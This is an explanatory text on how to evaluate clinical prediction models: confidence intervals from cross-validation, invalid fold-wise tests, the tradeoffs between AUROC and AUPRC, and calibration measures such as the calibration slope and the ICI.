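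But the folds are not independent. Each patient is used to test one model and train the other four, so any two training sets of 800 share 600 patients. If the dataset happens to contain an unusual mix of patients, all five models may perform worse than usual, and the spread across folds won't show the shift they have in common.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that, on average, the squared spread equals the true variance of a fold's score times (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between folds. If ρ were 0.2 with five folds, the true standard error of the mean would be 0.60 times the true standard deviation of a fold's score. Dividing the spread by √5 would give only about 0.40 times that standard deviation, which underestimates the standard error by a third.

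Estimating ρ from the same five scores cannot fix this, because the scores supply only a mean and a variance, and there are three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation. Using the held-out errors of all 1,000 patients instead doesn't help either. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator computed from one run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for the variance of the cross-validation result under every distribution of the data.

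The idea of the proof is fairly simple for a score that averages over patients, such as the Brier score. The variance of the mean error is a weighted sum of three quantities: the variance of one patient's error, the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold, and the covariance between the errors of two patients in different folds. For 1,000 patients in five folds, the weights are 0.001, 0.199 and 0.800. An estimate from the data is built from products of errors, and the product of two errors averages to their covariance plus the square of the expected error. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of these products averages to the variance of the mean error plus that square. Removing the square requires an estimate of it, but any estimate from the same run is also made of products, each of which brings in one of the unknown variances or covariances.

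Two non-overlapping groups of patients would solve the problem, because the product of two independent results averages to exactly the square of the mean. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, used this to construct an unbiased estimator of the variance. It requires at least 2g + 2 patients, where g is the size of each training set. With 1,000 patients, the standard error would therefore apply to models trained on at most 499, whereas five-fold cross-validation trains on 800.

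The dependence matters more in some problems than in others. Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult case with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, only four of which carried any information. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that drops weak predictors, and estimated its misclassification rate by cross-validation. They computed the standard error from the 90 individual errors as if these were independent, which is the more careful version of the usual calculation. The resulting 90 percent confidence intervals missed the true error rate 31 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. With few predictors and many patients, the usual standard error should be more accurate.

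### Repeating the split adds no patients

Many developers repeat five-fold cross-validation with different random seeds, perhaps a hundred times, and report the standard deviation of the hundred mean AUROCs. This number is usually very small, but it measures only how much the mean AUROC varies between seeds on the same dataset. O'Connell and Speiser show this by dividing the variance of a cross-validated score into two parts.

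Sampling variance comes from which patients happened to be in the dataset. Split noise comes from how those patients were assigned to folds. For R repetitions of k-fold cross-validation,

variance of the score = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R.

Each new seed reshuffles the same 1,000 patients, so the repetitions differ only by split noise. Suppose the sampling standard deviation is 0.027 and the split noise of one run has a standard deviation of 0.004. Averaging a hundred repetitions would lower the total standard deviation from 0.0273 to 0.0270. The developers would see a hundred means that differ by about 0.004 and might conclude that they know the AUROC to within 0.01, but a new sample of patients from the same hospital could easily change the estimate by 0.03. A seed that controls the training algorithm, such as the starting weights of a neural network, adds some variation,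 but the patients are still the same.

Split noise usually shrinks faster than sampling variation as datasets grow. Under the conditions O'Connell and Speiser consider typical, quadrupling the number of patients halves the sampling standard deviation but cuts the standard deviation of the split noise to about a quarter. The spread over seeds is therefore a worse guide to the margin of error in larger datasets. Repeating the cross-validation is still worthwhile, particularly for the AUROC with rare events, where split noise is largest, but it cannot supply a standard error.

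O'Connell and Speiser also explain what the standard AUROC formulas leave out. A patient affects the cross-validated score in two ways: through the result when held out, and through the effect on the models trained with that patient's data. Let V be the variance of the first effect, T the variance of the second, and C the covariance between them. To a first approximation, the variance of the k-fold score is

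(V + T + 2C)/n.

Hanley and McNeil's formula and DeLong's method treat the model as fixed, so they estimate only V/n and omit the refitting terms, T + 2C. The sum of these terms can be positive or negative, because C can be negative. A patient with a wrongly recorded outcome tends to lower the score when held out and to make the models worse when included in training. Such patients make C positive, so the standard error from the formulas is too small. A patient with a rare form of the disease may also lower the score when held out, but may improve the models when included in training, because the models learn to recognize that form. If patients like this predominate, C is negative, and the standard error from the formulas may be too large.

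The fold spread does no better. With five folds, O'Connell and Speiser's expressions imply that the squared spread divided by five averages about (V + T/16 − C/2)/n, which includes only a sixteenth of T and gives C the wrong sign.

The refitting terms vanish in large samples if developers judge a model by the same smooth measure they minimized to fit it, such as log loss for an ordinary logistic regression. They may not vanish for the AUROC, which is the proportion of pairs ranked correctly and which ordinary model fitting does not optimize. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, which used a simple smoothing model judged by the Brier score, the refitting terms made up 45 percent of the variance, so a formula that treats the model as fixed would have given a standard error about a quarter too small. O'Connell and Speiser do not claim that 45 percent is typical, and the figure will differ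 for other models and for the AUROC.

In the running example, 0.027 is a reasonable first estimate of the standard error if the model is simple, but it is probably too low if the model has many predictors relative to the number of patients.

### Better intervals and what they cost

The option that requires the least computation for the AUROC is an interval that Erin LeDell and co-workers published in 2015. It applies a calculation similar to DeLong's to each fold's held-out predictions, which the developers already have, so they don't need to fit any more models. Its proof assumes a limited number of folds and a model that converges to a fixed form as the data grow. Like DeLong's method, it leaves out the refitting terms.

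Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, provide a similar guarantee for measures that average over patients, such as the Brier score or the misclassification rate. Their simplest interval is almost the same as the one that failed in the simulation by Bates and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because their targets and conditions differ. Bayle and colleagues prove that the interval covers the average true error of the k models trained during cross-validation, provided that the dataset is large and replacing one training patient changes the held-out errors very little. Bates and colleagues wanted to cover the error of the model fitted to all the data, in a small dataset with far more predictors than observations. Some other intervals have guarantees at any sample size, but they are too wide to use. In a regression experiment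 by Bayle and colleagues, the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own.

The correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2003 costs a few more fits. The developers repeatedly split the data at random, for example into 90 percent for training and 10 percent for testing, and compute the standard deviation s of the J test scores. The usual squared standard error would be s²/J. Nadeau and Bengio use

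s² × (1/J + number of test patients/number of training patients).

The added term allows for correlation between the splits. Two random test sets of 10 percent share a tenth of their patients on average, so the correction assumes a correlation of 0.1 between their scores. In the running example, 25 such splits would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.082, since each test set has only ten cases. The uncorrected standard error is 0.082/5 = 0.016, which is far too small. The corrected one is 0.032, slightly above 0.027 partly because random splits test some patients more often than others. O'Connell and Speiser show that the assumed correlation is right only if the refitting terms are zero or happen to balance, and that otherwise the error can go in either direction.

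Bates and colleagues propose an interval based on a procedure they call nested cross-validation, a name also used for a tuning procedure with a different purpose. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the remaining folds, and compare the resulting estimate with the average error on the fold they set aside. The two can differ because the cross-validation estimate may be off and because the fold is small. They estimate the second contribution, which is easy to do, subtract it from the squared difference, and average the remainder over many random splits. This gives a direct estimate of how far off cross-validation estimates tend to be. With five folds and 25 repetitions, the method requires 625 model fits. It does not work for the AUROC, because it needs a separate error for each patient.

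The most direct approach is to bootstrap the whole procedure. The developers draw 1,000 patients with replacement, rerun the cross-validation on them, and repeat this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the resulting mean AUROCs includes the effect of refitting, which the formulas leave out. Copies of the same patient must stay in the same fold, or the models will be tested on patients they have already seen. Each resample contains only about 632 different patients, so models trained on it differ slightly from those trained on the original data. Five folds and 500 resamples require 2,500 fits, or more than 200,000 with nested tuning over twenty configurations. Cai and co-workers developed a version that removes the noise from splitting the data into folds, but according to O'Connell and Speiser it still needs thousands of fits.

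In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen methods for computing such intervals. They drew 500 separate datasets from each of 19 data sources, 18 of them simulated, to check how often a 95 percent interval contained the true error.

For datasets of about 100 observations, they recommend either the nested method of Bates and colleagues with at least 25 repetitions, or Nadeau and Bengio's Conservative-Z method. Conservative-Z splits the data into random halves, runs the procedure separately in each half, and estimates the variance from the difference between the two results. Its intervals are somewhat too wide because each half is smaller than the full dataset. For larger datasets, they recommend the Nadeau–Bengio correction with at least 25 random 90/10 splits, or a less computationally intensive version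 of Conservative-Z that requires 105 model fits.

The interval of Bayle and colleagues was narrow and took little compute, but it missed the true error somewhat too often and did badly with decision trees, which can change a lot when a single patient is added or removed. A single 90/10 split, treated as an ordinary test set, gave a much wider interval, but its coverage was surprisingly good, about four points short of the target, because it has no overlapping folds.

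Three limits of the benchmark matter for clinical models. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left out the AUROC, although they note that the Nadeau–Bengio correction and Conservative-Z could in principle be used for it. They also found that even the best methods tended to do worse when model fitting was highly random, often because of automated tuning. They analyzed three of the data sources separately because these had extreme outliers or highly correlated predictors, and every method performed very poorly on them with the usual error measures.

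For a clinical paper that reports an AUROC, LeDell's interval is a sensible minimum because it requires no model fits beyond those in the cross-validation. If the model is flexible or the dataset is small, the Nadeau–Bengio correction is a useful check and worth the 25 additional fits. If the two intervals differ substantially, the wider one is safer to report.

### Comparing two models fold by fold

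Developers also use the fold scores to argue that a new model is better than an old one. They run both models on the same folds, compute the difference in performance on each fold, and apply a paired t-test to the five or ten differences. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but like the fold scores, they are not, because the training sets overlap.

To find out how common this is, Zeng and colleagues searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for biomedical studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 that compared models by cross-validation. Of 1,875 such studies, 54 percent did not clearly report any statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. In 210 studies, the test used results from the folds and was described well enough to judge, and 204 of these (97 percent) treated the results as independent. The proportion was no lower in journals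 with stricter methodological policies or in studies that shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues note that some of their own earlier papers contain the same mistake.

To measure the consequences, they needed pairs of models with the same expected performance. They made two copies of a dataset and shuffled the outcome labels of the same percentage of observations in each, choosing the observations independently. They then trained the same algorithm on each copy. Because the two models have the same expected performance, a test at the 5 percent level should find a difference no more than 5 percent of the time. They repeated this in 420 scenarios with data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways.

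With a single run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test found a difference between two equally good models about 19 percent of the time. With 30 repetitions, it did so 77 percent of the time, and the rate approaches 100 percent with more repetitions. In any finite dataset, one of two equally good models will do slightly better by luck. As with the spread over seeds, repetition measures that accidental difference more precisely, and the t-test treats the results from all 300 folds as independent evidence. A developer who repeats the cross-validation to be thorough is therefore more likely to report an improvement that does not exist.

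DeLong's test, the usual way to compare two AUROCs, does not protect against false positives when applied to cross-validation predictions. On the forest cover data, its false positive rate was 21 percent with one run and 77 percent with 30.

The Nadeau–Bengio correction helped a great deal but was not always enough. Even with it, the false positive rate was significantly above 5 percent in 19 percent of the scenarios with five folds and in 44 percent of those with ten. The correction controlled the rate in a second kind of simulation, so its success depends on how the data are generated. This is to be expected, because the method assumes a correlation instead of estimating it.

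Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which also splits the patients into two non-overlapping halves. It runs cross-validation separately in each half and repeats this for many random splits. The two results from each split are independent, so SHARP can estimate both the variance and the correlation. It kept false positives near 5 percent in nearly all scenarios, and Zeng and colleagues report that it detected real differences at least as well as the other valid tests. With five folds and 60 splits, it requires 600 fits per model. Each fit uses 400 of the 1,000 patients in the running example, half as many as in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. This could favor a simple model over a flexible one that needs more data to outperform it.

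## AUROC and AUPRC: what each responds to and what neither can show

AUROC and AUPRC both depend on a model's predictions only through how those predictions rank patients. They weight parts of the ranking differently, and AUPRC also depends on how common the event is.

### Two averages of the false positive rate

The false positive rate (FPR) at a threshold is the share of controls whose predicted risk is above it, or one minus the specificity. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both scores as averages of this rate. For each case, they set the threshold at that case's own predicted risk, t, and find the false positive rate there. With π for the prevalence,

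AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all patients flagged at t],

where both averages run over the cases.

The AUROC formula is equivalent to the pair-counting definition, because the false positive rate with the threshold at a case's predicted risk is the share of controls ranked above that case. The AUPRC formula comes from Bayes' rule. Among flagged patients, the share who are controls is (1 − π) × FPR divided by the share of all patients flagged, and precision is one minus that result. Recall rises by the same amount each time the threshold passes a case, so averaging precision over recall is the same as averaging it over cases.

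In the six-patient example, the false positive rate is 0 when the threshold is set at case A's predicted risk and 0.25 when it is set at case C's. AUROC is therefore 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.875. AUPRC also divides each false positive rate by the share of patients flagged and multiplies the result by the share of controls, 4/6. At C's threshold the model flags three of the six patients, including C, so C's term is (0.25/0.5) × 4/6 = 0.33. AUPRC is then 1 − (0 + 0.33)/2 = 0.83, the same value as before.

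Apart from the prevalence, the two formulas differ only in that AUPRC divides by the share of patients flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a control with a very high predicted risk lowers AUPRC much more than a control in the middle of the ranking does.

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a case ranked directly below a control. Swapping the two patients fixes it. In the running example of 100 cases and 900 controls, every such fix raises AUROC by 1/90,000, but the gain in AUPRC depends on where the mistake is. If the top-ranked patient is a control and the next is a case, swapping them raises that case's precision from 1/2 to 1 and AUPRC by 0.005. If the mistake is at ranks 499 and 500, and 90 of the top 500 patients are cases, the fix raises AUPRC by about 0.0000036, roughly 1,400 times less than the swap at the top.

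They also state a theorem that fixing the higher of two mistakes always raises AUPRC more, but this is not always true. Suppose nine controls are ranked highest, followed by eleven cases, another control and one more case. Moving the first case up one place raises its precision from 1/10 to 1/9, a gain of 0.011. Moving the last case up one place raises its precision from 12/22 to 12/21, a gain of 0.026. In general, the gain is roughly the precision at that point divided by the number of patients flagged. The theorem is therefore a good guide for models whose precision is highest at the top of the ranking, but it can fail when many of the highest-ranked patients are controls.

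### The same model at two prevalences

Consider a threshold with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, in two hospitals that each have 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Controls flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

Precision is π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × FPR), where π is the prevalence and FPR is the false positive rate. AUROC need not change between the two hospitals, because sensitivity depends only on the cases and the false positive rate only on the controls. It will change if the cases or controls differ, for instance if one hospital sees milder disease.

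A hospital can use the same formula to predict precision at its own prevalence, but the sensitivity and false positive rate it enters are estimates. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows how to combine their 95 percent confidence intervals into an interval for precision, with a confidence level of 0.95², or about 90 percent.

AUPRC averages precision over all thresholds, so it too falls as prevalence falls. The size of the drop depends on how the scores are distributed. Under the standard assumption that the scores of cases and controls follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to an AUPRC of about 0.36 at a prevalence of 10 percent and about 0.11 at 2 percent.

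A study of Alzheimer's disease shows the effect in real patients. Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia within four years. These are the results for a random forest, first in five-fold cross-validation and then in people who had enrolled in later phases of the same research program:

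| | Cross-validation | Later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 741 | 411 |
| Prevalence | 32.4% | 17.8% |
| AUROC | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| AUPRC | 0.733 | 0.530 |

Judged by AUPRC alone, the model would seem to have deteriorated badly, but its AUROC was slightly higher. Bondade attributes the drop in AUPRC to the lower prevalence. That probably explains most of it, but the models were also trained on different data. The model for the later phases learned only from the 330 people in the earliest phase, half of whom developed dementia, whereas the cross-validation used everyone. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.86 goes with an AUPRC of about 0.76 at the higher prevalence and 0.62 at the lower one, so prevalence alone would account for about 0.14 of the 0.20 drop in the table.

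AUPRCs from datasets with different prevalences are not directly comparable, and neither subtracting nor dividing by the no-skill baseline, which equals the prevalence, makes them so. The random forest's AUPRC exceeded its baseline by 0.41 in cross-validation and by 0.35 in the later phases, but as a multiple of the baseline it rose from 2.3 to 3.0. These comparisons therefore don't settle whether the model got worse.

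The same difficulty arises within a single study. In *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026) predicted death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. They computed an AUPRC for each diagnostic group and considered both the average and the worst. The event rate was 8 percent among patients with musculoskeletal conditions and 39 percent among those with certain blood cancers and related tumors. It is still fair to compare two models on the same groups, but the group with the lowest AUPRC may simply be one where few patients had the event.

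### Why AUPRC moves more from fold to fold

AUPRC is most sensitive to the top of the ranking, where precision depends on very few patients. In one test fold of the running example, with 20 cases and 180 controls, the five highest-ranked patients might be cases and the sixth a control. If one odd blood result moves that control into first place, AUROC drops by 5/3,600, or 0.0014. The precisions at the five cases fall from 1 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, so AUPRC drops by 0.07, about fifty times as much. *Pointwise Sampling Uncertainties on the Precision-Recall Curve* (Urlus et al., 2023) likewise finds that the joint uncertainty in precision and recall can be large, especially at low recall.

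Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend two simple confidence intervals. One of them uses the standard error

√(A(1 − A)/n1),

where A is the AUPRC and n1 the number of cases. The number of controls does not appear at all. With an AUPRC of 0.36, the formula gives about 0.11 for a fold of 20 cases, while chance alone gives AUROC a spread of about 0.06. For all 100 cases, it gives 0.05. These figures may be a little high, because the intervals were somewhat conservative in the simulations.

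Those simulations also show that intervals computed from the folds can miss the true AUPRC too often. Boyd and colleagues drew scores from three pairs of distributions, generated 10,000 datasets for each setting, and checked how often a 95 percent interval contained the true AUPRC. At a prevalence of 10 percent, intervals based on the mean and variance of the AUPRCs from ten folds tended to contain it less than 95 percent of the time, and in a few settings less than 75 percent. Some still fell short with 10,000 patients. Bootstrap intervals also fell short in small samples, but the two formula-based intervals did not.

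The fold-based intervals were centered on the wrong values, though they were not too narrow on average. Estimates of AUPRC are biased when cases are few, and each of ten folds contains only a tenth of the cases. With 20 cases among 200 patients, each fold has two. Averaging the ten estimates does not remove the bias. The scores came directly from known distributions, so the results do not include the added problem of overlapping training sets that a real cross-validation would have.

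A narrow spread in AUPRC can also mislead when a model is weak, because a weak model's AUPRC stays close to the baseline. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) gives an example from 69,973 hospital records of patients with diabetes, about 9 percent of whom returned within 30 days. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.646, with a 95 percent interval 0.0144 wide, and an AUPRC of 0.166, with an interval 0.0131 wide. AUPRC had the narrower interval, but at this level of performance it also responds less than AUROC when a model improves.

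Beam put both metrics on one scale by raising the cases' predicted scores in small steps and recording the AUROC and AUPRC at each step. The AUPRC interval corresponded to an AUROC interval 0.0250 wide, more than 70 percent wider than AUROC's own interval. In simulations with bell-curve scores and prevalences from 1 to 50 percent, AUPRC was usually about 10 percent worse than AUROC at telling similar models apart. It was better only for excellent models, with an AUROC of 0.95, at prevalences of 20 percent or less. Beam concludes that under these assumptions developers should usually use AUROC to search for a model, even if their goal is a high AUPRC.

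Stratified folds hide the largest change AUPRC is likely to undergo in use, which comes from a change in prevalence. Every fold in the running example has a prevalence of exactly 10 percent, so prevalence adds nothing to the fold spread. At a hospital where 2 percent of patients have the event, AUPRC could fall from 0.36 to 0.11 with no change in AUROC. That drop is more than twice the expected fold spread. In the Alzheimer's study, stratification kept the prevalence in every fold near 32 percent, but the prevalence in the later phases was 17.8 percent.

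Random sampling would not reveal a change of that size either. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives a variance for average precision by treating the total number of cases, and the numbers of cases and controls in each score band, as random. This variance includes chance differences in prevalence between samples from one population, but not the difference between a specialist clinic and a general hospital.

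### Several AUPRCs from the same predictions

AUPRC can vary even when the predictions and prevalence are fixed. In a small dataset the precision-recall curve is only a set of points, and the area under it depends on how the software connects them. Average precision, which was 0.83 for the six patients, avoids this problem because it uses only the precision at each case.

The curve has two points at a recall of 0.5, because precision is 1 when the model flags only A and drops to 0.5 once it also flags B, a control. A program that joins the points with straight lines can start the line to the last case from either one. For the same model, the area is 0.79 if the line starts from the lower point and 0.92 if it starts from the higher point.

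Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is also wrong in principle. For example, one threshold might flag 5 cases and 5 controls, for a precision of 0.50, and a lower one might flag 10 cases and 30 controls, for a precision of 0.25. Halfway between them, the model would flag 7.5 cases and 17.5 controls on average, for a precision of 0.30, but a straight line gives 0.375. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, say that the correct, curved interpolation matters most when the points are far apart, which is common when there are few cases.

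Boyd and colleagues compared eight ways to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. They recommend average precision, straight lines drawn from the lower points, or a curved interpolation through the median precision at each recall. Another method, which keeps only the best points of the ROC curve, overestimated the area even with 10,000 patients.

The choice affects published results. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten popular programs used in more than 3,000 published studies. The programs ranked the same classifiers differently, and some gave values that were too high. The score's name doesn't reliably identify the method either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports "average precision" but computes it with the trapezoidal rule, which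 connects points on the curve with straight lines. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers' AUPRCs may therefore come from their software, so readers need to know which program and method each paper used.

### Whether AUPRC is better for rare events

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better score when events are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most cited source argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve, which is a claim about the curves and not about the areas under them.

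Saito and Rehmsmeier offer the best-known evidence in AUPRC's favor. In one of their simulations, a threshold flags half of the 1,000 cases and 16 percent of the controls. Precision is 76 percent with 1,000 controls, 160 of them false positives, but falls to 24 percent with 10,000 controls, 1,600 of them false positives. The ROC curve is the same both times, so a reader may see a low false positive rate and not realize how many false positives it implies.

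They also tested programs that search a genome for a type of short RNA, using 111 true examples and 13,444 false ones. One program, RNAmicro, had an AUROC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another, MiRFinder, had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist who can test only a few candidates in the laboratory would have good reason to prefer MiRFinder.

Medical researchers have also argued for AUPRC over AUROC when the outcome is rare. *The precision* (2015), a paper on biomarkers for rare diseases, recommends AUPRC because its correlation with positive predictive value was 0.995, compared with 0.724 for AUROC. But positive predictive value is another name for precision, and AUPRC is an average of precisions, so a high correlation is to be expected. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* uses AUPRC because, it argues, a large majority of patients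 without the outcome can produce a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity. The machine-learning paper *VAE-Inf* (2026) likewise warns that the abundant normal samples may dominate AUROC.

This objection misdescribes AUROC, which stays the same when more controls of the same kind are added, because the share of controls who outrank each case doesn't change. More controls do mean more false alarms at a given false positive rate. The preeclampsia study also used AUPRC to follow discrimination from day 0 to day 13. If the share of women with an adverse outcome changed over those days, AUPRC would have changed too, even if the model ranked patients just as well.

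The more serious argument for AUPRC is that the top of the ranking deserves more weight. Two of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated models, both with an AUROC of 0.80, show when this is true. Their score distributions make it possible to compute the sensitivities exactly:

| Controls flagged | Model with good early retrieval | Model with poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% of cases found | 4% of cases found |
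| 16% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

A clinic with room for only a few patients should choose the model with good early retrieval. AUPRC also favors that model, and Saito and Rehmsmeier found that it did so whether or not the event was rare. A screening program that must miss as few cancers as possible, and can accept many false alarms, should choose the other model. The right choice depends on what the hospital will do with the predictions, not only on how rare the event is.

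McDermott and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used and when missed cases are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They do not object to reporting both scores.

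Their concern about fairness comes from the extra weight AUPRC gives to high scores. If one group of patients has the event more often than another, its members tend to fill the top of the ranking, so improving the ranking within that group raises AUPRC most. Another theorem covers a model that is perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group. As that group's prevalence approaches zero, the single fix that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the higher-prevalence group.

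To test this, McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of 100 members each, with prevalences of 5 and 1 percent. In the more realistic version, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the ranking with the best score, and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Choosing by AUPRC improved it in the higher-prevalence group and made it worse in the lower-prevalence group. But the lower-prevalence group would have had only about one case per dataset, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of the likely size of the effect in a hospital.

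The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets, one of them clinical, and compared groups by sex and race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but when prevalences differed more, AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did, and the effect grew with the difference (rank correlation 0.905 over eight comparisons). None of the real differences in prevalence came close to the fivefold difference in the simulation. Developers have reason to check each group separately before choosing a model by AUPRC, but the experiments do not show that the choice usually harms patients.

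Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), writing for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods, object to AUPRC on broader grounds in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, mixes discrimination with prevalence, and ignores true negatives, the patients whom a model correctly spares from treatment. Ignoring true negatives involves an unstated assumption about how harmful each kind of error is. They see no reason to call AUROC misleading when events are rare, but note that no AUROC value is high enough by itself to make a model useful. They recommend reporting AUROC along with calibration and a measure of clinical utility.

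Defenders of AUPRC answer that clinicians need to know how many flagged patients have the disease. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* makes this case with HER2, a protein that guides the choice of breast cancer treatment. About 21 percent of its tissue slides were positive. It argues that AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 make the models appear marginally functional, while AUPRCs of 0.41 to 0.45 show only a modest improvement on the baseline. But under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC in the middle of the reported range corresponds to an AUPRC of about 0.42 at this prevalence. The AUPRC therefore adds little to what a reader could work out from the AUROC and the prevalence.

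AUPRC can distinguish between models that AUROC cannot, as with early retrieval or Beam's excellent models at low prevalence. But it describes a service with limited capacity only indirectly. If a team of nurses can call 50 patients a week, the share of the 50 highest-ranked patients who have the event is easier to understand than an average over every level of recall, most of which the team will never use. AUROC is the safer default for comparing models before anyone has settled on a use.

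### What neither score can show

Neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low. The STRATOS group illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In 894 women, 49 percent of whom had a malignant tumor, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 and an AUPRC of 0.89. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would change neither score, because the women would stay in the same order. But a predicted risk of 90 percent would become 0.9 percent, and nobody would reach the 10 percent threshold that clinicians often use to decide on more extensive surgery.

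AUROC and AUPRC also fail to detect less extreme errors in the predicted risks, so finding them requires a calibration check. Bondade corrected the Alzheimer's model's risks with Platt scaling, which passes every risk through the same S-shaped curve. In 206 people not used to fit the curve, the Brier score improved from 0.140 to 0.117, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851.

Both scores also average over thresholds, while a hospital typically acts on one. Clinicians who use the ADNEX threshold of 10 percent implicitly accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumor they treat this way. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds between 5 and 40 percent reasonable. A hospital cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.91 how many women would have unnecessary surgery at any of these thresholds, or how many cancers the model would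 miss. For that, it needs counts of true and false positives at the chosen threshold, or a measure such as net benefit that combines them.

In the HER2 study, the models found only 7 to 8 percent of the positive slides at the default threshold. Neither the AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 nor the AUPRC of 0.41 to 0.45 shows this. With a lower threshold, the models would find more of the positives, but both scores would stay the same.

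## Calibration checks inside and outside the development data

Two models with similar AUROCs can select very different numbers of patients for treatment if one is poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but predicted risks that were too high. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Even so, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models already in clinical use, found that only a third had been assessed for calibration.

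### Four levels of calibration

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues found an O:E of 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model in the STRATOS guidance, meaning there were 23 percent more malignant tumors than the model predicted.

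The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes ln[p/(1 − p)]. It is the value of a that best fits

log odds of the event = a + log odds of the predicted risk.

The ideal calibration intercept is 0, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the actual odds of malignancy were about 2.2 times the predicted odds (e^0.81 ≈ 2.2).

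Weak calibration also requires the predicted risks to have the right spread. The calibration slope is the value of b in

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk.

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If the slope b is 0.63 and the intercept a is 0, patients with predicted risks of 10 and 90 percent actually have risks of about 20 and 80 percent.

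Moderate calibration means predicted and observed risks agree at every level of predicted risk, not just on average. Developers check it with a calibration curve, which plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk. A smoothing method such as loess estimates the rate at each point from patients with similar predictions. A calibration slope of 1 and a calibration intercept of 0 do not guarantee moderate calibration, because the model can still overestimate risk in the middle of the range and underestimate it at both ends.

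The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the calibration curve and the predicted risks. E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of the same gaps. None of these measures shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, which is one reason the STRATOS group recommends the curve itself.

The ICI also makes models look worse than they are. An estimated curve varies randomly around the true one, and taking absolute values counts every deviation as an error. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that where the true error is zero, the expected absolute error is about 0.8 times the curve's standard error at that point. In one of its illustrations, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average. The bias is larger in small groups, so a model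 can seem less well calibrated for a minority just because the dataset contains fewer of its members. The paper's most effective correction shrinks all the errors by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus noise would produce the observed average.

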